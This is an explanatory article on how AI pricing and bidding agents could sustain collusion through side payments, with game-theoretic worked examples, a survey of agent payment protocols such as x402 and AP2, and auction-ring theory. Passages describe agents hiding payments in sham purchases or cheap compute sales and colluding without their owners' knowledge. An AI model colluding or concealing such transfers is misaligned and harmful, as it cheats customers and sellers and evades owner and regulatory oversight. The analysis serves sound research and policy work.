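# Side payments between AI agents and collusion

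## What side payments are and why colluding agents might need them

A side payment is a transfer of value between participants in a market or game, made outside its rules. For example, a bidder might pay a rival to stay away from an auction, or a manufacturer might buy a competitor's surplus stock on generous terms in return for help in keeping prices high. The transfer can be in money or in kind, which between AI agents might mean computing time, data or access to a model. Economists have studied side payments mostly in cartels, where the market may not divide the joint profit in a way that all members can accept.

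AI agents that set prices, bid or trade for their owners can face the same difficulty. Does the ability to pay each other let them sustain collusion that would otherwise collapse? If a rule or technical barrier blocks the payments, does the collusion end or continue by other means, such as taking turns?

### Collusion and ordinary cooperation

Collusion is coordinated behaviour that benefits the participants at the expense of someone outside the group, such as buyers or an auctioneer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is no generally agreed definition, and uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including systems with the same goals. Agents with the same goals have no reason to cheat on each other, so they do not need payments to prevent cheating. Payments matter when agents have mixed motives, meaning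 that each gains from the group's restraint but would gain even more by being the only one to break it.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the agreement. Two delivery agents that agree on who takes which route save fuel and hurt nobody, so they are not colluding. Two sellers' agents that agree on who serves which customer are colluding, because the customers can no longer choose between sellers. A payment between agents does not prove collusion, since an agent that pays another for an earlier loading slot is simply trading. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the difficulty of telling collusion from harmless cooperation the boundary problem, and warn that heavy penalties on every form of coordination would also deter the useful kind. Competition authorities face a similar trade-off over what rivals may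 tell each other. According to the OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026), permissive rules may help cartels and strict ones can discourage legitimate collaboration.

Tacit collusion arises from the participants' reactions to one another, without an agreement. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain that each firm keeps its price high because it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain in extra sales by undercutting. Explicit collusion adds communication. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will stay clear for AI agents, whose communication can take unfamiliar forms and whose decisions may align because of a common cause instead of a message. The law has relied on this distinction. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* argues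 that software which chooses its pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American prohibition on agreements in restraint of trade.

Side payments suit explicit collusion better than tacit collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms could compensate each other in kind, or through concessions in another market where they also compete, but they find such schemes implausible without an explicit agreement. Someone has to settle who pays whom, how much and for what. They were writing about firms run by people, for whom discussing such terms carries legal risk. Agents that exchange text as part of their work could settle the terms far more easily.

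### The coalition view

Cooperative game theory can describe the gains from collusion with a characteristic function v, which assigns to each possible coalition S the largest total payoff v(S) that its members can secure by acting jointly. A division of that total is feasible if the shares add up to no more than v(S), and individually rational if each member i gets at least v({i}), the amount it can secure alone. The whole group's surplus is what its members can earn together minus the sum of what each can earn alone.

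A single number can describe a group's prospects only under two assumptions, which Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, keep apart. One concerns the rules: participants must be free to make side payments. The other, transferable utility, concerns preferences. It holds when each player's utility has the form

U(x, ξ) = u(x) + ξ,

where x is the outcome of the game and ξ is the money the player receives or, if negative, pays. An extra unit of money then adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the outcome and however rich the player already is. A group can pick the outcome with the largest total and divide that total afterwards, because moving one unit from one member to another costs the payer exactly what the recipient gains.

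Kaneko and Wooders justify this assumption as an approximation for transfers that are small relative to the players' incomes. It is harder to justify for payments in kind, because ten hours of computing time may be worth a lot to an agent with a queue of jobs and nothing to one with idle machines.

In one of their examples, allowing payments can change the outcome of a vote. Three voters choose between options x and y by majority. Option x is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, while y is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. Without payments, voters 1 and 2 choose x. If payments are allowed, voter 3 can offer voter 2 a payment of 11 to support y, which leaves voter 2 with 11, voter 3 with 4 and voter 1 with nothing.

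Voter 1 can then make a counter-offer, and the bidding has no natural end. Voters 1 and 2 can secure 20 between them, and each of the other pairs can secure 15. Satisfying all three pairs at once would take a total of 25, but the group has only 20. The core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by itself, is therefore empty. Payments can break a coalition as well as build one, so customers or excluded rivals with money to offer may be able to break up a cartel.

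### The incentive constraint

The coalition view assumes that members will keep their bargain. Colluding firms normally cannot enforce a bargain in court, so keeping it has to be in each member's interest in every period. The theory of repeated games makes this condition precise.

Let C be an agent's payoff per period when everyone colludes, D its payoff in the one period when it cheats while the others still collude, and N its payoff per period when everyone competes. N is the competitive benchmark, where each agent plays its best one-period reply to the others. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend at interest rate R, δ equals 1/(1 + R).

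Suppose that any cheating ends the collusion for good. An agent that keeps to the arrangement collects C in every period, a stream worth C/(1 − δ) today. An agent that cheats collects D once and N ever after, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the agent's loss in each later period. Collusion becomes easier to sustain as the gain shrinks or the loss grows.

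When two identical firms sell the same product and split the monopoly profit, a firm that cheats doubles its profit for one period, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Collusion is therefore sustainable only if the firms' discount factor is at least 1/2. Ivaldi and colleagues show that with n identical firms this threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, because each firm earns a smaller share of the profit by colluding and can take more from the others by cheating. For three firms, the threshold is about 0.67.

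### A worked example with two unequal agents

Collusion becomes difficult when the gains are uneven. In the example below, two agents, A and B, earn a total of 15 by colluding, and we assume that no other outcome gives them a higher total.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per period when both collude | 10 | 5 |
| Payoff in the period when it cheats | 14 | 14 |
| Payoff per period when both compete | 6 | 4 |
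| Discount factor needed without a payment | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Discount factor needed if A pays B 1.78 each period | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Without payments, A will collude only if δ is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5, and B only if δ is at least (14 − 5)/(14 − 4) = 0.9. Collusion requires both agents, so they can collude only if δ is at least 0.9.

Now let δ be 0.8. A's collusive stream is worth 10/0.2 = 50, against 14 + 4 × 6 = 38 from cheating, so A would lose 12 by cheating. B's stream is worth 25, against 14 + 4 × 4 = 30 from cheating, so B would gain 5 by cheating and will do so. Suppose A pays B t per period, after each agent has seen that the other kept its word. These payments have a present value of 5t. Any t between 1 and 2.4 removes B's gain from cheating without making cheating profitable for A. At t = 2, A's stream is worth 40 and B's is worth 35, so neither gains by cheating.

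The payment that works for the widest range of discount factors makes the two agents' thresholds equal. With a transfer of t, A needs a discount factor of at least (4 + t)/8 and B needs at least (9 − t)/10. These thresholds are equal when t = 16/9 (about 1.78), and both are then 13/18 (about 0.72).

A could also keep to the agreement in the market, take its profit and then refuse to pay what it owes. Suppose that refusing ends the collusion, just as cheating would. A then saves 1.78 now but loses 2.22 in every later period, the difference between its net collusive payoff of 8.22 and the competitive payoff of 6. Paying is better when 1.78 ≤ 2.22 × δ/(1 − δ), which requires δ of at least 0.44. If A is patient enough to collude under this arrangement, it will therefore also be patient enough to pay.

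Dividing the sum of the two temptations (4 + 9 = 13) by the sum of the two denominators (8 + 10 = 18) also gives 13/18. Goldluecke and Kranz (2010), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, prove a general version of this result. When players can see each other's actions and pay each other, only the sum of the incentive constraints matters. A payment moves slack from a member who has plenty to one who has none, but it cannot add to the total. Below 13/18, no payment between A and B will therefore sustain the arrangement unless they can threaten something worse than a return to competition.

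Splitting the surplus evenly differs slightly from securing both agents' compliance. A and B earn a total of 15 when they collude and 10 (6 + 4) when they compete, so an equal split of the surplus gives each 2.5 more than its competitive payoff. To reach this split, A would pay B 1.5. B's threshold would then be 0.75, a little above the lowest attainable figure, because B has the stronger temptation to deviate and an equal split does not account for this.

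### Three jobs for a payment

The transfer from A to B evens out unequal gains. Members may also differ in patience, which can affect who pays whom. Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both are patient enough, full cooperation supports the best equilibrium payoffs, with the less patient player repeatedly paying the more patient one. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since the less patient player is more inclined to cheat. The arrangement is perhaps most like a loan, because the impatient player values early income more and the later payments resemble instalments.

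A payment can also reward a partner for staying out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues model two firms with different costs facing buyers who pay up to a fixed price. Suppose that price is 10, the firms' unit costs are 2 and 4, and buyers take one unit per period. If the firms share sales equally, the low-cost firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding, since a price war would still leave it a profit of 2 per unit. Giving that firm a larger share of the market lowers this threshold, but the other firm becomes more tempted to undercut as its share shrinks, so even the best split only brings the threshold for collusion down to 0.57.

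With a side payment, the low-cost firm can serve the whole market and pay the other 3 per period to produce nothing. Both firms then need a discount factor of only 0.5 to sustain collusion, the same as two identical firms. Their joint profit rises from 7 under equal shares to 8, because the cheaper producer makes every unit. Auction rings can also collude with or without side payments, and the literature on them calls cartels strong if their members can pay each other and weak if they cannot.

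Unlike other uses of side payments, compensation for an accidental breach is needed only when agents cannot see each other's actions clearly. When a seller's orders drop, the cause may be a partner's secret discount or a month of weak demand. If every suspicious signal sets off a price war, the group loses a lot of profit to false alarms. Goldluecke and Kranz show that payments can depend on the signal instead. After a bad signal, the member under suspicion pays a fine and collusion resumes in the next period. The punishment follows only if that member refuses to pay.

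The fine must be small enough that an agent would rather pay it than lose the arrangement. At δ = 0.8 and a routine payment of 2, agent A nets 8 per period, compared with 6 under competition. The future value of that gain of 2 per period is δ/(1 − δ) × 2 = 8, so A would hand over at most about 8 at one time, including the routine payment. Fines do not eliminate all losses from poor information. In some games with noisy signals, the best arrangement requires members to destroy money after a bad signal instead of passing it to each other.

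### Equal agents and blocked payments

Agents with identical payoffs that share equally may not need side payments. They have the same threshold for colluding, and a transfer from one to the other would only raise the payer's threshold. Competition cases loosely fit this pattern. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission's concern about tacit collusion in its merger decisions was largely confined to markets with two more or less symmetric firms. Prosecuted cartels, by contrast, had six members on average, often of very unequal size (Davies and Olczak, 2008). Explicit collusion thus seems to occur in groups where tacit collusion does not. But members of prosecuted cartels could talk as well as pay each other, and the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

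Pricing algorithms can collude without paying each other. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports simulations in which every type of algorithm tested had at least one collusive equilibrium when the sellers' costs were equal. When costs were unequal, collusion between agents using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, fell substantially once each side chose its strategy rationally. The sellers could only set prices, so the simulations don't show whether a side payment would have restored collusion.

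Payments can still be useful when the agents are symmetric. Goldluecke and Kranz use an example with two identical firms that choose how much to produce. If both produce little, each earns 10. If both produce a medium amount, each earns 7, which is the competitive result. If one produces little and the other a medium amount, the first earns 3 and the second earns 15.

If the only punishment for cheating is a return to competition, firms can sustain the equal arrangement only with a discount factor of at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 7) = 0.625. Less patient firms, with a discount factor as low as 0.5, can still sustain the unequal arrangement if the larger producer pays the smaller one 4 per period. That arrangement is worth 18 in total, compared with 14 under competition.

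Suppose a regulator now blocks the payment. The two identical firms can still collude by swapping roles every period, so that each alternates between earning 3 and 15. The firm earning 3 prefers to wait for its turn to earn 15 if (3 + 15δ)/(1 + δ) ≥ 7, which again holds when δ is at least 0.5. The firms would go on producing the same total amount as before, and their customers would be no better off. But if agents A and B had no way to share their gains except the payment, blocking it would end their collusion at any discount factor between 0.72 and 0.9.

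## Compute, data, API credits and model access as means of payment

At the end of 2026, AI agents can pay each other in money, computing time, data, credits for an online service or access to a model. Agent A could secure agent B's compliance with a payment of 1.78 per period because each unit A gave up was worth exactly one unit to B. Money comes close to meeting this condition, but the other means of payment often do not, which changes the collusive deals that agents can sustain with them.

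### A machine payment under x402

x402 is an open standard that attaches a payment to a web request. Its name comes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, in which reply code 402 means "Payment Required" but lay dormant for years. Suppose agent B sells a demand forecast for one cent and agent A wants to buy it. According to Coinbase's *How x402 works* and the more technical *x402 Specification v2*, the purchase runs as follows.

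1. A requests the forecast from B's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the currency, the wallet to pay, the payment network and a time limit (60 seconds in the specification's example).
3. A signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation names both wallets and the period in which it is valid, and includes a random number so that nobody can use it twice.
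4. B's server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to a blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount, the dates and A's balance.
5. B's server produces the forecast.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer, usually covering the network fee itself, and tells the server whether it succeeded.
7. The server sends A the forecast and a confirmation of payment.

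The payment is almost always in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer keeps at a value of one dollar). No person has to approve the purchase, and the specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the agent. Nothing in the exchange checks whether the forecast is worth its price. A could therefore make a side payment by buying something useless from B, as some human cartels hid payments in ordinary purchases.

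A can also give B a signed authorisation that becomes valid only next week, like a post-dated cheque. This might help if the two had agreed that A would pay once B had kept its prices up. But the transfer would fail if A had emptied its wallet in the meantime, so B would still have to trust A.

### Signed mandates under AP2

x402 moves the money without establishing whether the agent's owner wanted to spend it. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google developed, deals with that problem. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these particular goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase still to come, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

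Suppose an owner wants an agent to buy a data set overnight for at most $50. In AP2, the agent drafts open mandates that state the limits, such as a budget and a list of permitted payment methods. The owner signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code and not a language model. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

During the night the agent finds a data set for $45, and the seller sends a signed description of the sale. The agent signs a closed payment mandate and a closed checkout mandate for that sale only. Each includes a hash of the seller's description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the goods or the price. The company that holds the owner's payment details checks the payment mandate against the owner's limits before it releases a payment credential, and the seller checks the checkout mandate.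 Both checks produce signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

This hinders collusion less when an owner intends to pay a rival, because the owner can sign a broad mandate. An agent colluding without its owner's knowledge would have to fit the payments within limits written for other purposes, and it would leave a signed record of each one. AP2 also assumes a shopper and a seller, and version 0.2 does not yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

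Card companies have built similar controls. With Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, a business gives its agent a payment credential, spending limits and a list of permitted purchases. Mastercard and the payments company Antom have tested it in Singapore with an agent that bought digital services, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*.

### Who governs the standards, and how much money moves

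Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that created x402, has transferred it to a new x402 Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts the x402 Foundation, announced its launch on 14 July with 40 members, including Google, Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Amazon Web Services. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. A FIDO working group is now developing AP2 together with a contribution from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

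These organisations write the rules for messages but do not process payments. A facilitator could refuse to relay an x402 transfer between two suspected colluders, but the specification allows sellers to run their own facilitator. AP2 payments would be easier to block, because a company that holds the payment details has to approve each one.

Few agents seem to be paying for anything so far. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed payments from wallets to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like it came from AI agents.

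The range is wide because a simple script and an AI agent leave the same record on the blockchain. Hodge counted a payer as a possible agent only if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. An agent that buys the same service at the same price every day would fail this test, so the true share may be higher.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, used a different method and also found that about half the money was not real commerce. They traced who had funded each wallet behind 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain. In 21% of the payments, which made up 54% of the value, money went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% of the payments passed between wallets that appeared to be linked. Some of these wallets may belong to companies that hold wallets for many customers, so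 a link does not prove that one person controls both ends. Only about $188,000 could be shown to have reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue, although as much as $20.3 million may have been genuine.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports an adjusted total of $15.0 million for x402, and about $25,000 in the first few weeks of the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and Tempo. Card payments by agents are also at an early stage. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that the numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

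None of these counts was designed to detect collusion. They show that agents can pay each other and that the sums are small. They also show how hard it is to tell from a blockchain who controls a wallet, which would make side payments hard to trace.

### A draft protocol for buying compute

Agents can already use x402 to buy computing services, and its specification lists direct payments between agents among its uses. *Internet Agent Communication Protocol* (Gebauer, 2026) is a more specialised proposal, which one independent author submitted as an Internet-Draft in July. Anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This one has no official standing and expires in January 2027.

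Under the draft, an agent would first ask another for a quote. The seller would reply with an estimated cost in dollars, seconds of processor time and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The buyer would then send a purchase request with a budget limit. In the draft's example, an agent with a $50 limit buys 1,000 tokens' worth of computing for 50 cents. The seller returns a signed receipt that names both agents, the resource and the price.

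Before completing a sale, the seller's server would have to check that the buyer has enough budget and authority, and that the price is within the buyer's limit. It would not have to check whether the price is too low, so if agent A wanted to pay agent B in compute, it could sell B processor time for almost nothing. The receipt would record the price, but an auditor would need to know the market rate to recognise the sale as a gift.

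### How each medium compares with money

A side payment works like money only if the payer can hand it over in the right amount, the recipient can keep it for later, and both value it alike. It also matters whether the payer can take it back. The table shows what is usual for each medium, though individual contracts may differ.

| Medium | Can A transfer it? | Can A divide it? | Can B store it? | Do both value it alike? | Can A take it back? |
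|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin | Yes | Yes, into tiny fractions of a cent | Yes | Nearly | Only if B or an escrow agent returns it |
| Computing time | Yes, by running B's jobs | Yes | No | Only if both are short of it | Only hours not yet used |
| API credits | Often not, if tied to one account | Yes | Until they expire | Only if both need the service | Possibly, if A controls the account |
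| Data | Yes, by copying | To some extent | Yes, though it may go out of date | Rarely | No |
| Model access | Yes | Yes, by time or number of calls | No | Only if both need the model | Yes |

Computing time is easy to divide, but unused time can't be saved for later. If agent A paid agent B with time on A's machines, B would usually have to send its jobs to a competitor, which might reveal B's plans.

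API credits are prepaid units for an online service that programs use. If agent A's credits work only in A's account, A can still pay agent B by running B's requests through that account. Credits are almost as good as money to a recipient that was going to buy the same service anyway, but any credits beyond the amount it would have bought may be worth little to it.

A can pay B in data at almost no expense, because it sends a copy and keeps the original, but it may lose the advantage of being the only one to have the data. A data set also works as payment only once, so A would need new data for every period in which it owes B something. Recent sales records would meet that need and would also let B check whether A was keeping to the agreed prices. A can't take the data back once B has a copy, so B has no reason to refuse to cooperate for fear of losing it.

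Stablecoin payments are also hard to reverse, because the basic x402 exchange has no refund step. A colluding agent that pays in advance loses the money if its partner cheats, so it would do better to pay afterwards or in small instalments. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable stablecoin purchases for goods that arrive later. Honest buyers need this protection, but colluders could use it too if they could write their bargain as a condition of delivery.

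### When part of the payment is lost

Suppose A can pay B only in computing time, and B values a dollar's worth at 60 cents. The assumption of transferable utility then fails, because B gains less than A gives up. Each payment therefore reduces their joint gain from colluding. In the earlier example, that gain was 5 per period before any payments, because A and B together earned 15 by colluding and 10 by competing.

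With a discount factor of 0.8, A can sustain collusion by paying B any amount of money from 1 to 2.4 per period. If A pays in computing time instead, it has to give up at least 1.67 for B to receive 1. Collusion is still possible, but 0.67 is lost each period, which is 13% of the agents' joint gain of 5.

If the agents were slightly less patient, a payment in money would still work, but a payment in computing time would not. With a discount factor of 0.75, B needs to receive 1.5 and A can give up at most 2. A would lose 2.5 by giving B the required amount in computing time.

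More generally, let λ be B's value for a payment that costs A 1. If A gives up t, its threshold is still (4 + t)/8, but B's becomes (9 − λt)/10. Setting the two equal shows that collusion requires

δ ≥ (9 + 4λ)/(10 + 8λ).

| Value to B of a payment that costs A 1 (λ) | A gives up per period | B gains per period | Lost per period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 | 0.72 |
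| 0.60 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

If each dollar A gives up is worth only 60 cents to B, the sum of the two agents' incentive constraints no longer determines whether they can collude, because only 60% of A's slack can go toward covering B's shortfall.

A would not pay in compute if it could sell its computing time to someone else for more than 60 cents on the dollar and send B the money. The loss therefore matters mainly when a regulator or platform has blocked money payments. In this example, a block would end collusion between agents whose discount factor lies between 0.72 and 0.77. More patient agents would keep colluding and pay in compute, which would leave them worse off without helping their customers.

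Payments in kind can also be worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. If A's machines are idle, an hour that costs A 50 cents in electricity might be worth a dollar to B. With λ = 2, the discount factor needed would fall to 0.65. But A and B would gain from that trade even if they were competing, so it helps sustain collusion only if A would stop supplying B once B cheated.

### Model access as a threat

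Model access suits this use because the provider can withdraw it at any time. Suppose B already depends on a model that A runs, and losing it would reduce B's profit by 2 per period. If B cheats, A withdraws the model, and B then earns 2 per period under competition instead of 4. The minimum discount factor at which B will keep colluding falls from 0.90 to (14 − 5)/(14 − 2) = 0.75, even though A has paid B nothing.

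This threat adds to the agents' total slack, whereas a payment does not. If A also pays B 1.2 per period in money, both agents need a discount factor of only 0.65, compared with 0.72 for payments alone.

The strength of the threat depends on how much B relies on the model. If B could switch to a comparable one the next day, losing access would do it little harm. A may also hesitate to cut off a customer that pays well. But if the threat works, A never has to carry it out. B keeps using the model as before, so there is no transfer for a ban on side payments to stop.

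### Do agents need money to work together?

Two agents can agree on what a favour is worth. Larger groups may need a common unit, because a member with spare computing time may not want anything the intended recipient can offer in return. In a post on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, Imas and Krishnan tested how well language-model agents handle this problem.

Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. In every round, each could take one action, and an agent succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. The experiments compared four ways of organising the trade:

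- **Barter:** The agents negotiated swaps in pairs. This worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%.
- **A central planner:** A hub coordinated the trades, which made things only slightly better.
- **Credit:** The agents could give each other IOUs. A few more trades went through, but the improvement did not last as groups grew. The IOUs never came to circulate as money, although the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible.
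- **Money:** The agents made bids and offers on an exchange with a shared currency. Every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

The result for money depends partly on the design, since Imas and Krishnan built a frictionless exchange. In a run with eight agents, prices did not change. Imas and Krishnan conclude that agents will not invent institutions unaided and need someone else to set them up.

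The agents in these experiments were trading, not colluding, and had no joint profit to divide, but the results suggest that a pair of colluding agents could manage with payments in kind, while a group of a dozen would struggle without a common unit. The average prosecuted cartel has six members, which falls between the group sizes for which Imas and Krishnan report clear results. The weak results for IOUs matter less for a small cartel, because if A owes B for last month's restraint, B needs A to pay the debt but doesn't need anyone else to accept A's IOU as money.

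## Auction rings with and without money

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other in an auction. Only one of them can win the item, so the others may get nothing for holding back unless the winner pays them. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017) counts 438 bid-rigging cases that the US Department of Justice had filed since 1994. Payments between bidders appear in the department's records for 148 of them. The other rings may have hidden their payments or colluded without any.

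The rules of the auction affect how a ring works. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder acting alone does best to bid what the item is worth to it. An English auction, which is an open auction with rising bids, works much like a second-price auction because the price stops rising when the last rival drops out. Sellers can also set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept.

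### Identical bids or an internal auction

In *Bidding rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) worked out the best strategy for a ring whose members can pay each other (a strong cartel) and for one whose members cannot (a weak cartel). They found that a weak cartel can do no better than have all its members bid the reserve price, so that the winner is chosen at random.

A strong cartel in effect holds its own auction, or knockout, in which members compete for the right to be the ring's only serious bidder. The winner then buys the item at the reserve price and shares some of the savings with the others.

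Both rings want the item to go to the member who values it most, but each member knows only its own value. Every member would claim a high value if doing so cost nothing. Members of a weak cartel could back up their claims only by bidding more in the real auction, and that money would go to the seller. In a strong cartel, the money members pay to back up their claims stays within the ring.

### A worked example with two bidders

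Suppose two bidders want an item and the reserve price is zero. Each knows its own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that both values are below x is x², so the higher value is on average

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

The two values add up to 1 on average, so the lower one averages 1/3.

When the bidders compete in a second-price auction, the one with the higher value wins and pays the other's value. The higher value averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the bidders' expected joint surplus is 1/3. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half its value. The seller then receives half the higher value, which is again 1/3 on average, so the bidders' expected surplus is the same.

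In a weak cartel, both bidders bid zero and the seller picks one at random. The winner pays nothing and values the item at 1/2 on average, so the expected joint surplus is 1/2. In a strong cartel, the bidder with the higher value always wins and pays the seller nothing, which raises the expected joint surplus to 2/3.

| | Average value of the item to the winner | Seller's revenue | Bidders' joint surplus |
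|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weak cartel | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strong cartel | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

With two bidders, collusion with side payments raises their joint surplus from 1/3 to 2/3, and they can get half of that gain without payments. With n bidders, the joint surplus is 1/(n + 1) under competition, 1/2 in a weak cartel (without side payments) and n/(n + 1) in a strong one (with them), so a weak cartel gets half of the gain whatever the size of the ring.

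The seller loses all its revenue in both cases. If a regulator blocked payments and the ring switched to identical bids, the seller would be no better off, and the item would go to the wrong bidder half the time.

### Why a weak cartel cannot do better

The weak cartel's limit of 1/2 follows from the members' incentive to lie. Let Q(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v gets the item. A bidder can always act as if its value were slightly lower or higher than it is. To make honesty worthwhile, a bidder's expected payoff has to rise at the rate Q(v) as its value rises. A bidder with value 0 gets nothing without a side payment, so one with value v expects the area under Q between 0 and v. Averaged over all possible values, each bidder's expected payoff is

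∫₀¹ (1 − v) Q(v) dv.

Honesty also requires that Q never falls as v rises, and Q averages at most 1/2 because the two bidders share one item. The factor (1 − v) gives the most weight to low values, so the ring does best by making Q as large as possible there. It therefore sets Q to 1/2 for every value, which means choosing the winner at random. Each bidder then expects 1/4, and together they expect 1/2. Under competition, Q(v) = v, and each bidder expects 1/6.

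### How a knockout divides the gain

*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) describes a simple knockout for a strong cartel whose members are alike. Each member makes a sealed offer, and the member with the highest offer wins the right to bid and pays that amount to the others. In the two-bidder example, each member does best to offer a third of its value.

To see why, suppose the other member follows this rule and a member with value v makes the offer of someone with value r. It wins with probability r and keeps v − r/3, and otherwise it receives a third of the other's value. Its expected payoff is

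r(v − r/3) + ∫ᵣ¹ (x/3) dx.

The slope of this expression with respect to r is v − r, so the payoff is highest at r = v. If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the members offer 0.30 and 0.20. The first member gets the item at an auction price of zero, pays the second 0.30 and keeps a surplus of 0.60.

| Member's value | Expected payoff under competition | In a weak cartel | In a strong cartel |
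|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The strong cartel gives every member 1/6 more than competition does, whatever the member's value. The weak cartel helps members with middling values the most and does nothing for a member with a value of 1, which would have won anyway.

If high values are rarer than low ones, a bidder with a high value would lose by joining a weak cartel, which is a ring without side payments. Suppose the probability density of values falls steadily from 2 at a value of 0 to zero at a value of 1. A rival's value then averages 1/3, so a bidder with a value of 1 expects 2/3 from competing but only 1/2 from the ring's random draw. The bidder would refuse to join, even though the ring's total expected surplus would rise from 0.27 to 0.33. Condorelli's *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions* shows that when the density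 is strictly decreasing, no agreement without payments can improve on competition for bidders of every value. For any other density, the paper shows how to construct one that does.

Sellers may be able to exploit this weakness. *Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* (Che, Condorelli and Kim, 2018) identifies the most profitable auction in which a weak cartel cannot gain by colluding, for bidders whose values follow the same single-peaked distribution. The seller holds a standard auction with a minimum bid and, if nobody bids above the minimum, negotiates with the bidders one after another.

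### The temptation to cheat

These calculations assume that the ring can control its members' bids. If it can't, any member can break an agreement to bid identically and win for certain by bidding slightly more than the others. Identical bids are also conspicuous. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014) report in *Auctions and Bid Rigging* that identical bidding became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

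Members of a strong cartel in a first-price auction face the same temptation. In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.6, the ring's chosen bidder bids close to zero. The other member can take its payment of 0.3 and stay out, or outbid its partner by a trivial amount and win an item worth 0.6 to it. In a second-price auction, the chosen bidder can bid its full value of 0.9 without risk, because it pays nothing if nobody else bids. To win, a partner that broke the agreement would have to pay 0.9 for an item worth 0.6 to it.

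Marshall and Marx (2006) prove a general version of this point in *Bidder collusion*. They study rings that face outside competitors and can arrange payments but cannot control their members' bids. Such a ring can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction.

### The New York stamp ring

Eleven wholesale stamp dealers ran a strong cartel at English auctions, mainly in New York, until July 1997. The cartel had begun in the late 1970s or early 1980s. Asker studied the records of its last year, which cover more than 1,700 knockouts and include the members' bids and their payments to each other.

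Before each auction, members told an agent, a New York taxi and limousine driver, which lots they wanted and how much they would bid in the knockout. The highest bidder for each lot won the right to it. The driver or another agent then usually bid in the real auction, up to the winning knockout bid, which gave the ring control over its members' bids. The driver earned $30 an hour, plus $50 per auction from each member taking part.

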